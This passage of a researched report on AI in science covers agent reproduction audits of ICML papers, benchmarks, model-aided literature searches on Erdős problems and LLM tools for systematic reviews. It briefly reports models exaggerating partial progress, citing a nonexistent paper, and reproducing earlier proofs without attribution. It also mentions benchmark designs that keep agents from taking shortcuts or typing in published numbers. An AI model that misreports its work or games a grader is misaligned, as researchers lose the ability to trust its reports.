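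Finally, the agent publishes its commands, outputs, hardware and costs, and labels any test at reduced scale as "toy", so that other people can check its work. Pielke's *The Coming Replication Revolution* describes an audit that left out such records. The economist Tyler Cowen shared the audit, an anonymous, AI-assisted review of 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose estimates of wealth concentration are used to argue for taxing the rich. The auditors listed 53 major defects and 94 major contested choices. Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and noted that it came six days before a vote on a wealth tax in California. Readers could not rerun the audit to see which side was right, because the auditors released neither code nor data.

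### The audit of ICML's top papers

SAI chose the 168 papers that ICML accepted for oral presentation in 2026, about 0.7% of the 23,918 submissions. Its agents extracted the claims, downloaded the released materials, reran experiments where they could and compared the results. Public code was available for 104 of the papers.

According to *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), another Chinese report, 92 papers had at least five testable claims. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of these papers, and more than 80% in eight. Qazinform describes the 40% threshold as "more than two of those claims", which is equivalent only for a paper with exactly five claims. 机器之心 gives the same counts of 34 and eight, but out of 105 completed reruns. That is one more than the number of papers with code, and 机器之心 does not explain the difference. Using 105 instead of 92 as the total changes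 the shares little, from 37% to 32% above the 40% threshold and from 9% to 8% above the 80% threshold.

Much of the shortfall came from experiments that never ran properly. For the median paper, the agents reproduced only 28% to 30% of the claims. When SAI left out experiments that the agents had not run, had stopped early or could not fit on the available hardware, the median rose to 42% for papers with at least three testable claims. For example, if three of a paper's ten claims reproduced, four failed and three were not properly tested, leaving out the last three would raise its rate from 30% to about 43%.

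The paper opens by calling the other 58 of the 92 papers irreproducible, which goes too far. Agents may have confirmed up to 40% of the claims in each of those papers, and some of the remaining claims went untested. SAI also reviews research as a business, so it benefits if people think papers need more checking. Even so, the low rates matter to anyone who wants to build on these papers, because a researcher who downloads the code and can't get the result loses time whether the claim is false or a file is missing.

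### A public challenge on 2,226 papers

While SAI was publishing its audit, Hugging Face and alphaXiv, a site for discussing preprints, invited the public to do the same kind of audit on every paper ICML had accepted. The challenge ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Hugging Face offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 people who joined and asked for it, and one prize of $500 in credit for the best falsification or negative result.

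Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, and that the project extracted 35,908 claims from them. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and rated 266 papers (12%) as fully reproduced. In 23% of the papers, it found at least one claim that a logbook falsified or contested. Many other cases were inconclusive because files were missing or participants had run the experiment at a small scale.

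The challenge did turn up real mistakes, including a flawed theorem about robustness. In another paper, the loss function (the quantity training is meant to reduce) differed between the theory and the code. Filler tokens, which make texts equal in length, had distorted an evaluation. Short experiments had missed counterexamples to some claims because they appear only late in a run. The organisers contacted authors, who confirmed several findings and began to correct their papers.

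Some of the claimed falsifications were wrong. Independent teams also reached conflicting results on 242 papers, or 11% of the total. A conflict requires at least two attempts at the same paper, so if some papers had only one, the rate among the rest was higher. A single agent's verdict on a paper is therefore provisional, especially when the verdict is that the paper is wrong.

### How agents perform in controlled tests

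Benchmark organisers know the right answers in advance, so they can tell an agent's mistakes from a paper's. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce results from scientific code. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues treat it as saturated, meaning the best agents score so high that accuracy no longer separates them well. They argue for studying what accuracy doesn't measure, such as whether agents take shortcuts, give the same answer when run again or cope with unfamiliar papers.

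These results differ greatly from those of the ICML audit. One likely reason is that agents can now run code more easily than they can handle incomplete releases and very large experiments. Benchmark scores may also overstate how well an agent can handle papers unlike those in the benchmark.

*PaperBench*, by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, is harder because the agent has to replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024 from scratch, without the original authors' code. Those authors helped to write the marking schemes, which together contain 8,316 separate outcomes, according to Scale AI's *OpenAI's PaperBench*. The graders run each agent's program in a fresh virtual machine, so the agent cannot just type in the published numbers. They award partial credit for writing the right code, running it and matching the results, so an agent that scores 50% may not have replicated any paper in full.

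In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) also had an agent work from the paper alone. They turned each claim into a target and let the agent finish only when its files contained evidence for every target. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* reports that the agent matched all 158 targets in 12 runs on four papers. Four papers are too few to compare with SAI's 168, and an agent that has to keep working until it succeeds will succeed more often.

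In repeated runs, agents also divided the same paper into different sets of claims to check, which affects any score based on the share of claims that match. Suppose nine of ten numbers in a table match. An agent that treats each number as a claim reports 90%, while one that treats the whole table as a single claim reports 0%. Results based on SAI's thresholds of 40% and 80% therefore depend partly on how its agents divided each paper.

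The Institute for Replication, a network that reruns published social science, compared human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams on the same kind of work (Brodeur et al., 2025, described in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*). The AI-led teams did clearly worse than the others. Companies have since replaced the models those teams used, so the ranking may no longer hold.

### Why a failed rerun does not prove a claim false

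A rerun may fail because of the authors, the software, the agent or the budget. The table lists the main causes and what would resolve each.

| Cause | Example | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing files | The judge model absent from the public code | The authors supply the files |
| Broken libraries | A new version drops a function that the code needs | Someone installs the old version |
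| Retired models | Four ICML oral papers relied on models that are no longer available | An exact rerun is impossible |
| Too little compute | Experiments too large for SAI's hardware | A rerun at full scale |
| Unclear method | Several reasonable ways to select the data | The authors state their choice |
| Agent error | Falsifications that reviewers later disproved | An independent rerun and a human check |
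| False claim | The flawed robustness theorem | An expert confirms the flaw |

Most of these failures are weak evidence of whether the finding is true. Four of the five scores in O'Connell's *ClaroAI-Bench*, a test on 35 biomedical papers, measure whether an agent can find the data, get access to it, obtain the code and rebuild the environment. Only the fifth concerns the result. A paper on confidential patient records may score badly on access even if its analysis is correct.

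An experiment can't be repeated exactly once the model it used has been retired. Hugging Face let participants replace a closed model with a similar open one, and counted the result as a full reproduction as long as the model was not the paper's contribution. This keeps old work testable, but if the effect disappears, the new model may be the reason, and nobody can rerun the original to check.

A rerun at a smaller scale can end up testing something other than the original claim. Ighomena's logbook in the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* examines a claim that certain penalties during training can produce honest behaviour. Ighomena did no training, but sent five mathematics problems to a finished model and recorded the outcome as evidence against the claim, with a "toy" label. Because that model never underwent the training in question, its answers cannot count against a claim about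 what the training does.

Even with the right data and enough computing power, an agent may misunderstand the method. Гоменюк describes an experiment in which agents tried to repeat the full analysis in each of 14 astronomy papers. For one paper, the researchers fixed 12 versions of the calculation in advance, varying which objects to include, which parts of the sky to leave out and whether to correct the measured parallaxes. Parallax is the apparent shift of a star against more distant objects, and astronomers use it to calculate distance. The answers ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, or from 20% below to 31% above the published value of about 2.70, and only one version matched that value.

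The paper did state the missing correction, which adds 0.02 milliarcseconds to each parallax. The agents had the number but did not recognise its importance until they saw its effect. Distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by the parallax in milliarcseconds, so the correction matters more for distant stars. A star with a parallax of 1 moves from 1 kiloparsec to 0.98, a change of 2%, while one with a parallax of 0.2 moves from 5 kiloparsecs to about 4.5, or 9%. An astronomer might apply the correction out of habit, but an agent that skipped it could report a failed reproduction even though its arithmetic and the paper were both correct.

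The same experiment shows why a match is also weak evidence. When the results of 12 reasonable analyses vary so widely, one may be near 2.70 by chance. The researchers guarded against this by running all 12 before looking for a match. In 11 of the 13 papers from *Nature*, they also found ambiguities that allowed more than one analysis.

### Cost and time

Reproducing results has traditionally taken a lot of human labour. *PaperRepro* (2026) cites a project in which 347 researchers reproduced 110 social science papers, about three people per paper. It also cites a psychology project that spent more than five years on 100 studies, but that project repeated the experiments with new participants, which coding agents cannot do.

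In the ICML challenge, 1,221 people and their agents covered 2,226 papers in 19 days, or nearly two papers per person. The comparison favours the agents, since many of their attempts were small or incomplete and they reproduced only 266 papers in full. Neither figure includes the hours of work per paper, so the labour saved is unknown.

Running an AI agent can cost little. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that 21,730 attempts at benchmark tasks in coding, science and other areas cost $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. Rerunning a whole paper usually takes longer than such a task, and the experiment itself may need far more computing power than the agent. 机器之心 reports that SAI used Google Cloud's list prices to estimate the cost of rerunning ICML oral papers in full, and the median was about $8,900. Of the 105 papers, 17 would cost more than $100,000,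 and one nearly $2.2 million. The $20 credit in the public challenge would cover about 0.2% of the median cost, which helps explain why so many participants scaled their experiments down.

Pielke argues that the cost of independently checking published research has collapsed. This is plausible for economics or climate statistics, where a laptop may finish the calculation in minutes and most of the expense used to be a skilled person's time. If the research involved training large models, using an AI agent saves labour, but whoever checks the results still has to pay for the training.

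Some checks don't require a rerun. An agent can compare the advertised 0.77% with the released 6.31% just by counting parameters in a file. Checking the code for a missing script takes similarly little work, so an auditor with a small budget could run such checks on every paper and save full reruns for results that many people rely on.

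## Finding results that were published and then overlooked

Researchers who never find a correct published result may prove it again or drop a line of work that needed it. Much of the evidence on whether AI can find overlooked results comes from a list of mathematics problems. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, and nobody kept track of which ones had answers. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them at erdosproblems.com, where he marks each one as open or solved.

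### How a published result disappears

A result can be overlooked because its paper has an uninformative title. As a graduate student, Mehtaab Sawhney spent time on Erdős Problem #490 and praised it to fellow students before he found its solution in a 1976 paper titled "On a problem of P. Erdős". The story comes from Bubeck, Coester and colleagues' *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies by 14 researchers, half of them at OpenAI.

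Results are even harder to find when they use different vocabulary from the question. Erdős Problem #515 is whether, for a certain kind of function, there is always a path to infinity along which some integrals stay finite. A 1984 paper settles this with a more general theorem about subharmonic functions, which include the logarithm of the size of every function in the problem. The paper never mentions Erdős or his question, and the most recognisable part of the question, the integral, is hard to type into a search engine.

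Other answers are in papers about something else. The solution to #1043 is a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and even the reviewer for MathSciNet, a standard mathematics database, overlooked it. Most of the work behind that comment is in an earlier paper in German. A remark in a 1981 paper answers #1089, but the mathematicians who wrote it seem not to have known that. Erdős himself missed the answer to #333, which follows from a theorem he had published with a colleague before he posed the question.

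### Searching for a statement instead of a phrase

A keyword search returns documents that contain the words in the query, so a search for the terms in #515 would probably miss a paper on subharmonic functions. Mathematicians work around this by following long chains of references or guessing which phrase another author would have used. Semantic search turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers, which are similar when the meanings are similar, and looks for the closest match. An LLM with a search tool can also restate a question in another field's terms, read the papers it finds, and work out whether a theorem in one of them implies the answer.

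Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, used this approach on Bloom's list. They gave GPT-5 a link or screenshot for each problem and told it to look online for a solution or partial progress despite the "open" label. They ran many searches in parallel, had GPT-5 filter the responses, and read the remaining references themselves. Some references led to others. For example, the 1961 paper on #1043 relies on the German one, which GPT-5 translated and explained so they could check the proof.

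GPT-5 sometimes had to supply a missing step. Problem #750 concerns independent sets, which are groups of points in a network with no links between them. The problem is to find a network of a certain kind in which every portion of *m* points contains an independent set of at least (½ − ε)*m* points. GPT-5 found a 1982 paper with a result about bipartite pieces, which are pieces that split into two independent sets. In that result, every portion of *m* points contains a bipartite piece of at least (1 − ε)*m* points. The larger of its two independent sets has at least half the piece's points, or (½ − ε/2)*m*, which is more than the problem requires. This deduction is easy, but an ordinary search engine could not have made it.

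Checking a reference can also require care. In #515, the logarithm falls to minus infinity wherever the function is zero, so the 1984 theorem applies only if the paper's definition allows such points. GPT-5 pointed to the passages that settle this, and later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27.

### The October 2025 announcement

Sawhney's first success was problem #339. Erdős had posed it in a 100-page paper cited by about 700 works, any of which might have contained the answer. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first query. After thousands more queries, Sawhney and Sellke had found published solutions to ten problems that Bloom listed as open, and partial progress on 11 others. Bubeck and colleagues count ten problems with partial progress because they list #1041 separately as a corrected misprint.

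On 12 October, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI accurately described the first find, writing that GPT-5 had "solved" #339 by realising that someone else had done so 20 years earlier, according to eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025). After Sellke announced the full set, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Many readers took this to mean new proofs. Bloom called it "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" meant only that he knew of no paper with a solution. Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

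The announcement was wrong to claim a discovery for any of the ten problems, but it was still good evidence that GPT-5 could find overlooked papers. Bloom had missed these papers even though he maintains the list, and visitors to his site had discussed #339 without finding the solution that GPT-5 later found. Bloom said that GPT-5 had been very useful for searching the literature.

### From density estimation to multi-objective optimisation

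Bubeck and colleagues also describe a search that began with a new theorem. In August 2025, Nikita Zhivotovskiy of the University of California, Berkeley, and four co-authors proved a result about representing a large set of points by a few of its members. Suppose a shop scores its laptops for speed and battery life. A shortlist is a 1.1-ratio cover if, for every laptop, some laptop on the shortlist scores at least 1/1.1 (about 91%) as high on both measures. In general, a subset *A* is an α-ratio cover of a set *K* if every point θ in *K* has a point φ in *A* with θⱼ ≤ αφⱼ for every coordinate *j*. The team proved that any convex, closed and bounded set of points with *d* non-negative coordinates has a 32-ratio cover with at most 2⁸ᵈ members.

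They wanted the theorem for density estimation, which means estimating the probability distribution that produced some data. In that problem, the coordinates are weights for mixing *d* known distributions. If every weight in θ is at most α times the matching weight in φ, the density of the θ mixture is at most α times that of the φ mixture everywhere. A short list of weight vectors can therefore represent all the mixtures.

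Zhivotovskiy asked GPT-5 for similar results in other areas. After eight minutes it returned several, including a paper from 2000 on multi-objective optimisation, the study of choices with competing goals. The paper's "approximate Pareto set" is a ratio cover under another name, although the link looked like a hallucination at first. If scores range from 1/*R* to *R*, the paper's bound for a (1 + ε)-ratio cover is of order (log *R*/ε)ᵈ⁻¹, which grows with *R*. Because of this link, the team extended their own theorem to (1 + ε)-ratio covers. For convex sets they obtained a bound of order (log(1/ε)/ε)ᵈ⁻¹, which does not depend on *R*.

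GPT-5 could not have copied the connection from the team's paper, which was not yet public. Zhivotovskiy thinks that without GPT-5 the team would have had to ask several experts and get lucky. This is a single success chosen for publication, so it does not show how often such questions produce nothing useful.

### Google DeepMind's sweep of the list

In December 2025, researchers led by Google DeepMind ran an agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom still listed as open. Aletheia could cite a published solution or write its own proof, and it discarded responses that failed its own checks. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for the responses that passed.

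| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Responses that passed Aletheia's own checks | 212 |
| Responses that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| No earlier solution known | 4 |

The 50 answers that were correct but beside the point often relied on an interpretation that made the problem trivial. Of the 13 useful answers, five cited a published solution. For another four, Aletheia produced a proof and people later found an earlier proof. Aletheia solved two of the remaining four problems in full and two in part. The team's experts thought that none of these four would make a research paper, and that some were student exercises.

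The count of new solutions was once nine. It fell as the team and outside experts found more prior work, and fell again after the paper came out. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, still gives an earlier count of five new solutions and eight old ones.

Some of these questions are elementary. Problem #397, for example, is whether products of different central binomial coefficients (the number of ways to choose *m* objects from 2*m*) are equal in only finitely many cases. Aletheia found a formula that gives infinitely many. In the first, the coefficients for *m* = 3, 4 and 50 have the same product as those for 2, 6 and 49. The problem turned out to be a variant of one used in 2012 to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

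### New proofs and unattributed old ones

Hobbyists were working through the same list. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used an LLM to solve #333. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts that within hours another user pointed to the paper in which Erdős had already answered it. In January, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve #728, and this time nobody found an earlier solution. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, called it a milestone, though he noted that earlier authors had proved similar results by similar methods.

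In May, OpenAI announced a much more important result, a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture (#90). An internal model found it using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the proof to a leading journal without hesitation. An overlooked earlier solution is much less likely here, because many mathematicians had worked on the conjecture and published partial results. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom call the result, along with #146 and #183, a watershed for AI. They describe many of the other Erdős problems solved by AI as obscure questions that required only slight changes to familiar techniques.

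When a problem is obscure, it is hard to tell whether a model has discovered a solution or recalled one. A model may reproduce a proof from its training data without giving the source, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". Bubeck and colleagues describe a case in which Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how many parity checks, tests of whether a sum is even or odd, are needed to exclude every clique in a network of *n* points. (A clique is a group of points that are all linked to each other.) After several false arguments, GPT-5 proved that at least *n*/2 checks, rounded down, are needed. The two researchers found a construction matching this bound and thought they had settled a question that had interested them for years. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the same answer nearly three years earlier, and GPT-5's proof of the lower bound was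 exactly his.

When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro what it knew about the question, it cited Alon's paper, which an earlier request for a proof had not turned up. People looking for new proofs sometimes discourage a search on purpose. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they presented problems as easier than they were. A prompt shared in the forum thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem* told the model not to search the internet. Such prompts may help a model attempt a proof, but someone else then has to check for earlier work.

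A model whose proof matches an earlier one may have found it independently. Aletheia's answer to #935 used the same construction that Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, had posted in a comment there in November 2025. The comment was too recent to be in the training data, and Aletheia's logs show that it never opened the page. The logs for #1089 contain no mention of the 1981 paper with the answer but many citations of its sequel, and the team considers unconscious copying very likely.

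### How often a search succeeds

Bloom's list had 685 open problems at the end of October 2025. Finding ten solutions among roughly that many problems is a success rate of about 1.5%, or 3% with the partial results. DeepMind's sweep of 700 problems led to nine earlier solutions, or 1.3%, although people had to find four of them. These rates are low, but most problems on the list probably have no published solution for a search to find.

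Recall is more informative, and there is some indirect evidence about it. Aletheia found published solutions to #591, #705 and #992 two months after Sawhney and Sellke had GPT-5 search the open problems. Those solutions had been in print for years, so GPT-5 had evidently missed them. Tao and Bloom have begun to post unsuccessful AI searches on the site. Bubeck and colleagues call such a search a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in print, but GPT-5's three misses suggest that one unsuccessful search is weak evidence.

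Some papers also can't be found online. Tao called GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to Erdős problem #281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Someone then noticed that the solution already followed from a 1936 result and an obscure theorem that is apparently not available online. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof differed from the older one, so its method may still be new.

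Success rates for new proofs are hard to compare, because people choose different problems and seldom report failures. The Decoder cites a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems in which 1% to 2% succeeded. In May 2026, another DeepMind team reported that an agent had solved nine of 353 problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine were separate statements drawn from seven problems, and only four of the seven were unambiguously resolved.

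Their own benchmark has 68 open problems, which Bloom picked for interest and difficulty. Each of five models had one attempt per problem and a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. The models could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but in a related test on open conjectures, access to that collection had made no difference to accuracy. Finding the right paper seems to help most when it already contains all or most of the answer.

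### How much checking each hit takes

A person can usually check a reference by reading it. Sawhney and Sellke found GPT-5's references generally accurate and easy to verify, and saw no invented ones, though GPT-5 sometimes exaggerated partial progress. GPT-5 Pro once gave Gowers a paper that did not exist, and when he complained, it gave him a highly relevant paper but named the wrong authors. None of the three reported how many hours the checking took.

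New proofs take far more work to check. DeepMind's mathematicians judged 200 responses to get 13 useful answers. That is about 15 responses for each useful answer, and 50 for each answer with no known predecessor. Non-specialists first cut the candidates to 27, which specialists then examined, with help from outside experts where novelty was in doubt. Mathematicians sometimes disagreed even about correctness. Four of five accepted Aletheia's first proof for #1051, but the fifth thought one step was not rigorous enough, and they never resolved the disagreement.

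The slowest part was finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended question. Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof line by line, can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it is new or that it addresses the intended question.

This limits what anyone can yet conclude from the much larger set of results OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. An unreleased model attempted about 4,000 problems, and the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results have a formal version that a computer can check. The DeepMind team needed weeks and the help of outside experts to establish the novelty of a handful of much simpler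 proofs.

### Whether Bloom's list resembles ordinary science

Bloom's list of Erdős problems is unusually well suited to this kind of search because each problem is a precise statement, and a reader can decide whether a theorem settles it. A biologist who asks whether anyone has explained an odd result in a cell culture has no such test, since ten papers might each be partly relevant. Erdős problems are also mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which suit LLMs. Bloom told Physics World that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a more abstract field. Researchers have returned to his list repeatedly. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) surveys open problems that AI is said to have solved, and 14 of its 50 selected entries are related to Erdős.

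The solutions on the list may also matter less than lost results elsewhere. Feng and colleagues attribute the "open" status of the problems that Aletheia resolved to obscurity rather than difficulty. They suspect that people had already proved some of the supposedly new results but didn't think them worth publishing. Recovering an answer that few people needed saves little work, though Sawhney's time on #490 shows that it sometimes saves some.

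Searches from current research are better evidence of practical value. Gowers asked GPT-5 whether a certain set of functions was compact, a property he needed for a proof. In 22 seconds it gave him an argument based on a lemma he had never heard of, and he confirmed online that the lemma existed. He estimates this saved him one to three hours. A student then pointed out that he had asked about the wrong condition, so he had to ask GPT-5 a revised question. Gowers says he would probably soon have found most of what it gave him without it.

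## Summarising and pooling many studies

Individual studies can be too small to show an effect that becomes clear when their results are pooled. The standard example is streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, which doctors tested on heart attack patients in 33 trials between 1959 and 1988. *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (Lau, Antman and colleagues, 1992) added these trials in chronological order and recalculated the combined result after each one. The combined result showed a statistically significant fall in deaths by 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients. The remaining 25 trials, with 34,542 patients, made the estimate more precise but hardly changed it.

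The combined odds ratio in 1973 was 0.74, so the drug cut the odds of dying by 26%. If 19% of patients die without it, as in the control groups covered by a 1985 review, about 15% die with it. On this reading, researchers kept withholding an effective drug from control groups for 15 years, and other doctors learned of the benefit far too late.

Boesen and Gluud dispute this in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction* (2024). The early trials compared streptokinase with heparin, glucose, a placebo or nothing at all, and counted deaths over periods ranging from three weeks to six months. Testing for significance after every new trial also makes a false positive more likely. Boesen and Gluud therefore used a threshold that starts very strict and relaxes as more patients take part. The evidence crossed it only in 1985, when the two largest trials, with nearly 29,000 patients between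 them, had already begun. They conclude that both trials were justified, because the earlier ones were too different from one another and too prone to bias to pool at all. Both authors work at the Copenhagen unit where this method originated, and they did not register their analysis in advance.

Slow summarising caused only part of the delay. The group behind the largest trial had pooled the earlier trials in 1982 and again in 1985, and its second review reported a highly significant benefit. But doctors at the time were reluctant to trust pooled results, so the group still ran its own trial. Software that pooled the eight trials in 1973 would have produced a summary nine years sooner, but doctors would probably have doubted that too.

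### The steps of a systematic review

*meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a set of LLM agents for writing systematic reviews, estimates that a traditional review takes about 1,100 person-hours and 67 weeks. The most efficient workflow on record took 61 hours.

*MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a review of whether people who have recovered from depression relapse less often if they keep taking antidepressants. The review's inclusion rules specify the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome. Two or three reviewers screen the titles and abstracts, which can number in the tens of thousands, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*. A study on the right subject may still be ineligible, for instance because it followed patients too briefly.

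The reviewers extract the result from each eligible study, along with a description of what it refers to. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses the description. An accurate relapse rate may still spoil the analysis if it belongs to the wrong time point or group of patients. The reviewers also judge how far to trust each study, usually with a standard questionnaire about how patients were assigned to treatments, how many dropped out and who measured the outcome.

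The last step is to pool the numbers, which researchers call meta-analysis. The usual method gives more weight to more precise studies. If study *i* finds an effect *yᵢ* with a standard error *sᵢ*, then:

weight *wᵢ* = 1 ÷ *sᵢ*²

pooled effect = Σ*wᵢyᵢ* ÷ Σ*wᵢ*

standard error of the pooled effect = 1 ÷ √Σ*wᵢ*

Suppose three trials measure how far a drug lowers blood pressure.

| Trial | Fall (mmHg) | Standard error | Weight | Weight × fall |
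|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.625 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | | | 1.3125 | 6.625 |

The pooled fall is 6.625 ÷ 1.3125, or 5.0 mmHg, with a standard error of 0.87. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from 3.3 to 6.8. A plain average would be 6.3, because it counts the imprecise trial A as heavily as trial C.

This calculation assumes that all three trials estimate the same true effect. If the effect differs between hospitals or groups of patients, statisticians use a random-effects analysis, which adds the variance between studies, τ², to each *sᵢ*². With τ² = 4, the weights become 0.05, 0.125 and 0.2. The pooled fall is then 5.3, and the interval widens to between 2.1 and 8.5.

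Statistical software does the sum in a moment, so AI can only save time in the earlier steps. The most time-consuming is screening.

### Why a missed study does more harm than a wrongly included one

When a screener lets an irrelevant abstract through, it wastes a little time because someone has to read the full paper before dropping it. Wrongly rejecting a relevant abstract is harder to notice, because nobody looks at the paper again and nothing in the pooled result shows that it is missing.

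Suppose the search had also returned a fourth trial, D, which found no effect and had a standard error of 1. Its weight is 1, so the pooled estimate becomes a fall of 6.625 ÷ 2.3125, or 2.9 mmHg. A review that misses D reports 5.0 instead, with a confidence interval that excludes 2.9. Missing studies does the most harm when the misses follow a pattern. The New Republic points out that AI tools often work only from freely available papers, so they may systematically leave out paywalled ones.

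The argument holds only if a person reads the papers that pass screening. If software runs the whole review, an irrelevant study can enter the pooled analysis unchecked.

### otto-SR

The best-known attempt to automate these steps is otto-SR. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a preprint first posted in June 2025, compared it with graduate-level researchers working in pairs. According to UBC Wiki, otto-SR used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction.

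In five reviews with 32,357 papers to screen, otto-SR kept 96.7% of the relevant papers and pairs of human reviewers kept 81.7%. This share is called recall, or sensitivity in medical research. Both otto-SR and the human pairs rejected about 98% of the irrelevant papers. At these rates, if a search returned 10,000 papers, 50 of them relevant, otto-SR would miss about two relevant papers and a human pair about nine. Each would also let through around 200 irrelevant papers for someone to read in full. When extracting data, otto-SR got 93.1% of data points right, compared with 79.7% for the human pairs.

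The team then ran otto-SR on a complete issue of 12 reviews from Cochrane, which is known for rigorous medical reviews. There were 146,276 papers to screen. The run took two days and replaced about 12 work-years of ordinary reviewing, according to the first version of the abstract, which rvallee copied into an online forum. otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews had 64. The new data made the result statistically significant in two reviews and no longer significant in one.

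These figures are less impressive than they look. The team asked otto-SR to update the reviews as well as repeat them, so some of the 50 extra studies may have appeared after the original searches ended. A result can also gain or lose statistical significance when the estimate barely changes, so the three changed verdicts would not necessarily change treatment. The screening test treated the original reviewers' final decisions as correct, although the Cochrane rerun suggests that such reviewers overlook eligible studies.

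The team has become more cautious. The first abstract claimed that LLMs could conduct reviews "autonomously" and with "superhuman performance". The revised abstract drops both claims and explains that two people checked every discrepancy in the Cochrane rerun. A hospital or health ministry therefore cannot tell from the two-day figure how much labour a trustworthy update would take.

otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per Cochrane review, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. That fits nine reviews with no wrongly excluded study and three with at least one. Small miss rates add up when a review needs every study. If a tool has a 96.7% chance of keeping each of 20 relevant papers, and the chances are independent, it keeps all 20 only about half the time. For human pairs at 81.7%, the chance is below 2%.

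### Tests by other teams

Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, tested whether people could safely read only the abstracts that an AI ranked highest. They repeated the searches behind 25 recent Cochrane reviews and asked GPT-5 to rank the 144,120 abstracts by how likely each was to qualify. The top 15% contained 79% of the main publications included in the Cochrane reviews, but finding all of them would have meant reading the top 89%. Sung and colleagues could not explain why some eligible studies ranked so low, and they conclude that people still need to check every abstract.

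This conclusion holds if a review must find every relevant study, but pairs of human reviewers also miss some. Someone who read only the top 15% of GPT-5's ranking would have found roughly the same share of studies as the human pairs in the otto-SR test, with about a seventh of the reading. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different reviews and their tasks were not identical. Sung and colleagues used a single prompt for all 25 reviews and acknowledge that a better one might have improved the ranking.

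Results vary widely between tests. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* evaluates three LLMs on five reviews, and *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* evaluates two others on one review. The table shows their results alongside those for otto-SR.

| Screener | Reviews | Share of relevant papers kept |
|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 5 | 96.7% |
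| Human pairs | the same 5 | 81.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 others | 90.5–100% |
| Llama 3.1 | the same 5 others | 90–100% |
| Qwen 2.5 | the same 5 others | 76.7–88.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 | 1 | 67.5% |

Llama 3.3 is newer than Llama 3.1 but did much worse, so the topic and the prompt probably matter at least as much as the model. The team that tested Llama 3.1 revised its prompts repeatedly to avoid missing studies, and still cut the number of abstracts for people to read by 62% to 97%. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a model that scores well on one review may do badly on another.

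Cochrane and three other organisations that oversee such reviews reached a similar conclusion in November 2025. In a joint statement, they held reviewers responsible for whatever an AI tool produces and told them to test it rigorously before using it. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, who co-wrote the statement, told The New Republic that the evidence did not support a "blanket roll-out" of any tool. Cochrane is running its own trial of two commercial products, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, with results due in late 2026.

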